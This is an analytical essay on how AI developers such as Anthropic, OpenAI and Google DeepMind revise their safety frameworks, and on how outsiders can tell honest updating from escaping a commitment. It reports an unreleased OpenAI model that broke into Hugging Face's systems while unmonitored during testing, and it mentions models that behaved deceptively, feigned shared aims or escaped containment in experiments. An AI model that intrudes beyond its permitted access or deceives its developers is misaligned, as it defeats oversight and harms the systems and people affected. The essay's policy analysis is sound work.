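In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its first policy, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the number of groups building the technology was "rapidly increasing". They also suggested that companies might agree to limit the growth of AI capability, according to *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian news report by Antena 3. If leading developers already expected competition, an honest condition for stopping should have included it. Anthropic could have written, for example, that it would pause unless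 a competitor was within six months of catching up.

The people drafting these policies knew they could include an exception for a rival's progress. METR's 2023 proposal and Karnofsky's 2024 paper both allowed for exceptions when rivals were careless. Anthropic's first policy also had an exception, but only for extreme emergencies, so readers could reasonably conclude that ordinary commercial competition did not justify dropping the condition.

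Defenders can reply that people in 2023 knew there would be rivals but didn't know how little governments would do about them. If regulators had soon turned the voluntary promises into rules for everyone, the exception would hardly have mattered. Stating the exception early might also have done harm, because a promise to stop unless others continue gives everyone an excuse to continue.

This is a decent reply, but parts of the record weaken it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, did not regard the political disappointment as news. And when Anthropic withdrew the promise, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake one that has paused, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had changed its mind about what it would do in that situation. It was entitled to do so, but it should not present the change as a response to something competitors had done.

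A rival's progress is little evidence of whether a developer's own model is dangerous, but it can change what the developer would achieve by stopping. The developer might have a good reason to continue, for instance if it alone could limit the harm from a rival's model. The objection therefore succeeds against the way Anthropic presented its old promise, but is weaker against the new policy, which openly depends on what rivals do.

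### A stop that binds everyone

By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, having developers in democratic countries set common limits, and then seeking agreement with other governments. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support soon afterwards. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of the leading US developers signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

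Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman thought companies could begin without new laws or an exemption. In a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". OpenAI's competitor clause is consistent with that statement only if the company strictly applies the clause's limit on overall risk.

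On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for a law covering only the leading developers. The fullest account is *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.

- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.

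- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.

- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

- Regulators would block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved when AI helps to build the next AI. If a company produced a new model every four months, staff could study each model's behavior during a 90-day wait, and the model would then have only about one month to help with its successor.

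The fifth principle is an if-then commitment that takes the most important decisions away from the developer. An outside agency would set the threshold, as in the stopping rules that worked best for Boulding's executives. The law would bind all the leading American companies, so none could use another's actions to excuse its own. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

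Amodei's critics disagree about how the proposal would fail. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who could switch it off. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam also argues that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers. The first complaint is serious because a regulator that can block training could be captured or misuse its power. The second is weaker because the law would exempt smaller companies, though it could still discourage them from growing.

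Others want much more than Amodei's plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports safety experts' view that it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. But he objects to the strategy behind the essay, arguing that Anthropic also encourages everyone else to go faster when it competes at the front to set a good example.

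Amodei's essay also gives no figures for the capability thresholds. Developers had trouble defining the higher levels in their own frameworks, and an agency may find it just as hard.

### A limit the companies would set themselves

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had outlined the idea eight days earlier (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Developers would agree to keep model capabilities within a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki warned that AI could be speeding up its own development as soon as 2027.

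Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this into an essay, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that limits are necessary even for a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding.

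OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Developers could check a numerical limit more easily than one defined by a phrase like "substantially accelerating".

Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much more capable in other ways, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants to use other tests. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because it calculates them on internal code.

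The larger gaps are that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. An agreement without penalties could work for companies that would gladly stop if they knew the others had, though someone would still have to check. It would not stop companies that want the lead enough to continue regardless. Amodei's law is designed for both kinds of company, which makes it the stronger proposal if Congress can pass it. The advantage of OpenAI's proposal is that companies could start right away.

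OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. It did so without knowing whether other companies were following similar standards. Together with Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, this shows that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, six weeks uses up nearly half its lead. The argument against stopping alone is strongest for much longer pauses, such as a year.

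Neither proposal would bind a developer in China. Amodei relies on export controls to keep Chinese companies behind, and he estimates that the gap is now rarely more than six to twelve months. President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Alberto, Chinese leader Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Democrats' gains in the November elections may make a US law more likely, but they do much less for the chances of an agreement with China. Without such an agreement, American companies can still argue that a less careful rival will set the pace of AI development.

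## How can an outsider tell honest updating from escape?

An outsider can rarely be certain, but six features of a revision provide evidence: its reason, its direction, its timing, how fully the developer announced it, what replaced the old protection, and who approved it. Each is weak evidence alone, because honest developers also loosen rules at awkward moments and describe the changes badly.

A revision is an escape if the developer would have kept the old rule when keeping it didn't hurt the company. It is honest updating if the developer would have made the change anyway. A developer can be escaping a rule and still sincerely believe its reasons for changing it. Many real revisions are probably a mixture, since a rule can be both badly drafted and inconvenient.

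### The six signs

A developer that has learned something since it wrote a rule may have a good reason to change it. If it could have given the same reason on the day it wrote the rule, it has probably learned only that the rule is hard to keep. Anthropic, for example, cited careless rivals when it withdrew its commitment to pause, but it had already considered them in version 2 of its policy and written a narrower answer. Under that version's clause, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

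But it is easy to call something foreseeable afterwards. AI also changes so fast that a developer looking for an excuse can find some new fact to cite.

Whether a company weakens or strengthens a rule is weak evidence of its motives. Suppose a company writes ten rules in 2023, when nobody has any experience with such rules, and makes seven too strict and three too lax. If it later corrects all ten without regard for its own convenience, seven of the changes will weaken the rules. Correcting an over-ambitious first draft can therefore look much like backing out of promises. Strengthening a rule doesn't show much good faith either, because a company can easily tighten a limit that none of its models is near.

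Timing is more suggestive, since a change made while every model is far from the threshold can't exempt a current product. But developers also learn most about a threshold as they approach it, so a late revision may still be honest. In 2025, several developers had models near a threshold, so almost any revision came when some model was close to one.

The timing of a change can also mislead outsiders. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same week that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company rolled back its safeguards. They found no clear link, and there probably wasn't one, because Anthropic was refusing to give way on the two points it cared about, AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who criticised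 the company's early statements, also says in the exchange Mowshowitz reproduces that drafts close to the final text had circulated widely among staff for at least three months.

An honest developer has less reason to hide a change, so a full announcement is mildly reassuring. But a careless developer can forget to mention a harmless edit, and one that expects journalists to notice a weakened commitment has little reason not to announce it.

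An outsider learns more by asking whether some other protection would still stop the same dangerous model. If so, the developer has gained little by changing the rule, whatever its motive. But the developer is usually the one who judges whether the substitute is equal. Some rules also need no substitute, because the danger they guarded against turned out not to exist.

Approval from someone who could refuse and has no stake in continuing would be strong evidence that a revision is honest. None of the frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to refuse a revision, so outsiders can't yet use such approval to tell honest revisions from escapes.

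### A worked example

An outsider can combine the signs using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose a developer weakened a commitment while a model was near the trigger, and announced the change in full. The outsider starts at even odds between honest updating and escape, then estimates how often each sign would appear under each explanation. The figures are invented.

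| Sign | Chance if the developer is escaping | Chance if it is updating honestly |
|---|---|---|
| The change is a weakening | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| It comes near a trigger | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The developer announces it fully | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All three together | 0.135 | 0.098 |

The last row multiplies the three figures above it. The probability of escape is 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.098), or 58%.

Honest developers may also tend to revise near triggers, because that is when they discover what is wrong with their rules. If the chance of that timing is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the honest product doubles to 0.196 and the probability of escape falls to 41%. Changing one disputable guess is therefore enough to move the probability of escape from above 50% to below it.

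The starting point matters even more. With the original figures, a friend of the company who began at 20% would end at 26%, and a critic who began at 80% would end at 85%. This may help explain why people can read the same changelog and keep their original opinions. Better evidence would move them further. If an outsider with the power to refuse the change had approved it, and such approval would occur in 30% of honest revisions but only 5% of escapes, the 58% would fall to 19%.

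Multiplying the figures also assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether the developer is escaping, which is probably false. When a model is near a trigger, journalists read every edit, so an escaping developer might announce the change 60% of the time instead of 30%. That doubles the escape product to 0.27, and the answer returns to 58% even with the more generous timing figure for honest developers.

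The 0.7 probability that an honest developer clearly announces a change also looks too high. In the revisions Zhu studied, developers clearly announced only 36% of material changes. If honest developers announced 70% of their changes and escaping ones 30%, about 86% of the changes would have to be escapes. That is implausible, because the total includes strengthenings and additions. Honest developers must often describe their changes badly, so the quality of an announcement is only weak evidence of whether a change is honest.

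### Four revisions

The table applies the six signs to four revisions. Approval has no column because insiders approved all four.

| Revision | Evidence of honest updating | Evidence of escape | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025: excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Trusted insiders are very hard to stop; the company described the edit accurately | Came eight days before it activated ASL-3; no reason based on the danger; no substitute | Towards escape |
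| OpenAI, April 2025: adds a competitor clause | Listed in the changelog; the clause has strict conditions | The reason was foreseeable; came three months before OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent high for biology | Slightly towards honesty |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025: removes "2x" from the AI research threshold | Nobody had a way to measure the 2x; the early warnings Google had reported concerned other dangers | Google called the definitions "sharpened"; no equally checkable replacement | Slightly towards escape |
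| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026: withdraws the promise to pause | Ambiguous test results were new; the company argued its case openly and before reaching the higher thresholds | Rivals and late safeguards were foreseeable; nothing else requires a stop when rivals are close and careless | Hard to classify |

Of the four changes, the insider footnote looks most like escape because of its timing and because it came with neither a reason nor a substitute. It is also the smallest change, so someone could be fairly confident that it was an escape and still not think it mattered much. A dated memo showing that security staff had asked for the edit months before the launch would make honest updating more plausible, and Anthropic could publish one if it exists.

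The competitor clause looks more like honest updating than escape, but that judgement covers only OpenAI's reasons for adding it. OpenAI could have written the clause in good faith and still made its safeguards depend too much on the least careful company.

Google's edit is harder to judge. Dropping a number that nobody could measure is defensible, but the difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why Google also narrowed the threshold from models that could speed up research to models that had already done so.

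Version 3.0 is hard to classify because the test is whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if doing so hadn't hurt the company. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe, mainly because Anthropic would fall behind. Falling behind would be both the loss to the company and the alleged loss to the public, so an outsider can't separate the two by looking at what the company did. Outsiders will see honest updating if they accept the argument, and a firm protecting its position and believing what suits it if they don't. The six signs can't settle that disagreement because it depends on how rivals would respond to a pause.

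### Rewriting the rules with a model at the limit

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a revision to its safety framework, and the timing looked bad. Early that month, it had tested an unreleased model, Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human help. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as critical. If it had, the 2025 framework would have required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

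On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. A different unreleased model had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing.

OpenAI's conduct suggests honest updating, despite the suspicious timing of rewriting a limit as its own model reaches it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

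OpenAI also began requiring new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. Constantin reports that the model behind the breach had gone unmonitored because OpenAI underestimated what it could do. This new information supports a stricter rule.

A company interested only in getting out of its promise would have had little reason to take on these burdens first. But OpenAI announced the rewrite before the new text was finished, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement which direction the changes would go or what would replace the halt. They can check by taking a model that would count as critical under the 2025 wording and seeing whether the new wording still requires OpenAI to stop developing it. If it does, the bad timing hardly matters. If it doesn't, the August pauses are a poor substitute, because OpenAI could end them whenever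 it liked.

### Weaker rules without bad faith

A framework can weaken without anyone intending it. Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, described one way this happens, which she called structural secrecy. When specialists divide the work, no team sees how far the organisation as a whole has departed from the original standard.

Suppose a company's security team narrows the list of thieves it must stop, its testing team doubles the interval between tests, and a lawyer changes "will" to "may". Each has a decent reason, and each looks mainly at one paragraph. Small changes can also add up over time. If a sixfold safety buffer shrinks by a fifth in each of five revisions, it ends up less than twofold, a cut of about two-thirds that nobody proposed.

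Zhu thinks structural secrecy explains why so many changelogs are vague. The people who write them describe the revision as they understood it, theme by theme, and miss the individual commitments that changed within each theme. But structural secrecy doesn't explain why developers are clearer about commitments they strengthen than about those they weaken.

Here Zhu uses the idea of decoupling, in which an organisation's formal rules come to differ from what it does. The idea comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and from Nils Brunsson, who called it organised hypocrisy. An organisation that wants outsiders to approve of its rules tends to say more about what it has added than about what it has loosened. This need not be deliberate. Zhu notes that the people writing the changelog may simply be keen on the new parts.

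The evidence for decoupling is modest, because the gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears if a vague mention counts as an announcement.

A company's safety practices can be stricter or weaker than its public text suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. When Anthropic's weapons filters were off for contractors, its practice fell short of the text, which had not changed.

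Weakening a framework can bring its text back into line with what the company already does. Mowshowitz thinks that by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was deciding whether to go ahead mostly by asking whether its own arguments seemed reasonable. If so, version 3.0 of its framework changed the company's behaviour less than the wording suggests, and the real weakening happened earlier, in a series of judgements that a changelog would not have recorded.

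These explanations matter when deciding whom to blame, but they are less reassuring to anyone relying on the limit. A safety buffer that has shrunk by accident leaves as little time to react as one that somebody shrank on purpose.

### Is clinging to an old threshold the real mistake?

A defender of the developers can argue that the charge of escalation applies to their critics instead. A threshold written in 2023 was part of a plan based on what people then believed about tests, governments and rivals. If those conditions have changed and a company sticks to the threshold because it once announced it, the company is showing plan continuation bias, like a pilot who follows a flight plan into a storm. On this view, the critics who want the company to keep its word are urging it to make that mistake.

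In the exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas describes something like mourning for the spirit of Anthropic's first policy, but thinks it was a bad way for a careful developer to set safety rules. Specifying exact and sensible thresholds years ahead proved extremely hard. He counts it as a partial success that companies learned this through voluntary promises, before anyone had written the same thresholds into law. A company that ignored such experience would spend its safety budget on meeting a bad rule, and might have less left for a danger the rule had missed.

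But this argument supports changing a threshold, and developers have used it to justify changes that go further. Evidence that a test is poor supports writing a better test. To justify removing the stop, a developer needs evidence that the danger is smaller than it thought, or that stopping wouldn't reduce it. When the Flight Safety Foundation concluded that its rule for unstable approaches was unrealistic, it proposed moving the compulsory go-around to a lower height, rather than leaving the decision to the crew all the way to the runway.

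A company that keeps an outdated limit loses time and money, but one that discards a sound limit may impose a catastrophe on people who had no say in the decision. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to relax a limit, though not every old limit is worth keeping.

The other reply is that a limit the developer can revise at will doesn't restrain it. A condition for stopping matters only when the developer would rather continue, which is also when it will most want to change the condition. If it can do so freely, it will stop only when it would have stopped anyway. Karnofsky's answer, that version 3.0 took him a year, shows that revision at Anthropic isn't always easy, but according to the insider footnote it can still happen days before a launch.

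Beeminder, a service for people who want to keep their own resolutions, offers a compromise between a rule that nobody can change and one that an AI company can change overnight. The essay *You create rules, rules create you* (2025) explains how it works. A user commits to, say, exercising three times a week, and pays an agreed penalty for failing. The user may relax the commitment at any time, but the change takes a week to come into force, so they can't get out of today's run because it is raining.

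A safety framework could copy this by applying tighter rules at once and looser ones after a delay of, for instance, six months. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old insider standard. But version 3.0 would have come into force in late August 2026, well before Anthropic found in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. So the delay would constrain a company that acts on impulse but not one that plans ahead. It would also leave a harmful rule in place for half a year, so the framework would need an exception for emergencies, preferably one that requires approval from someone outside the company.

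### Borrowing a limit from the past

Even with a delay, standards can shift a little at a time, as they did for the shuttle's O-rings. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, proposes that developers resist this by acting as though they had written their commitments several years ago and adopting now whatever protections they would have promised then.

The post describes a hypothetical list of triggers from 2020. AI development would pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy experiment, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close, so on this view companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and companies put them in place. Even if someone doubts that a model has truly met a trigger, the post argues that companies should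 hold back a system that looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

The exercise does show how far expectations have moved. Someone who heard in 2020 that a company's unreleased model would break out of a test and into another firm's systems would probably have expected the company to stop everything, but OpenAI stopped only some things.

As a binding rule, though, the proposal has a serious flaw. Its author wrote the list after 2020, already knowing which triggers models had met, and a person who wants a pause can always imagine a past commitment that requires one. A developer does the reverse when it rewrites a threshold that its model is about to cross. People in 2020 could also have been wrong. A rule against any ability to act as an agent would have blocked many useful coding tools, and a pause "until researchers agree" could easily never end.

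Outsiders can tell honest updating from escape much more easily when developers have published their commitments. Developers could keep their old thresholds visible after setting new ones by publishing, with each major model, which of the old thresholds the model would have crossed and why they no longer think crossing them matters.

Anthropic could still run the five self-copying tasks from its 2023 policy and apply the pass mark set for them. Google could estimate whether AI progress had doubled from its 2020–2024 rate, and explain its method. Readers could then compare the new model with the original standard as well as with the last exception, though neither company would have to stop because of the results.
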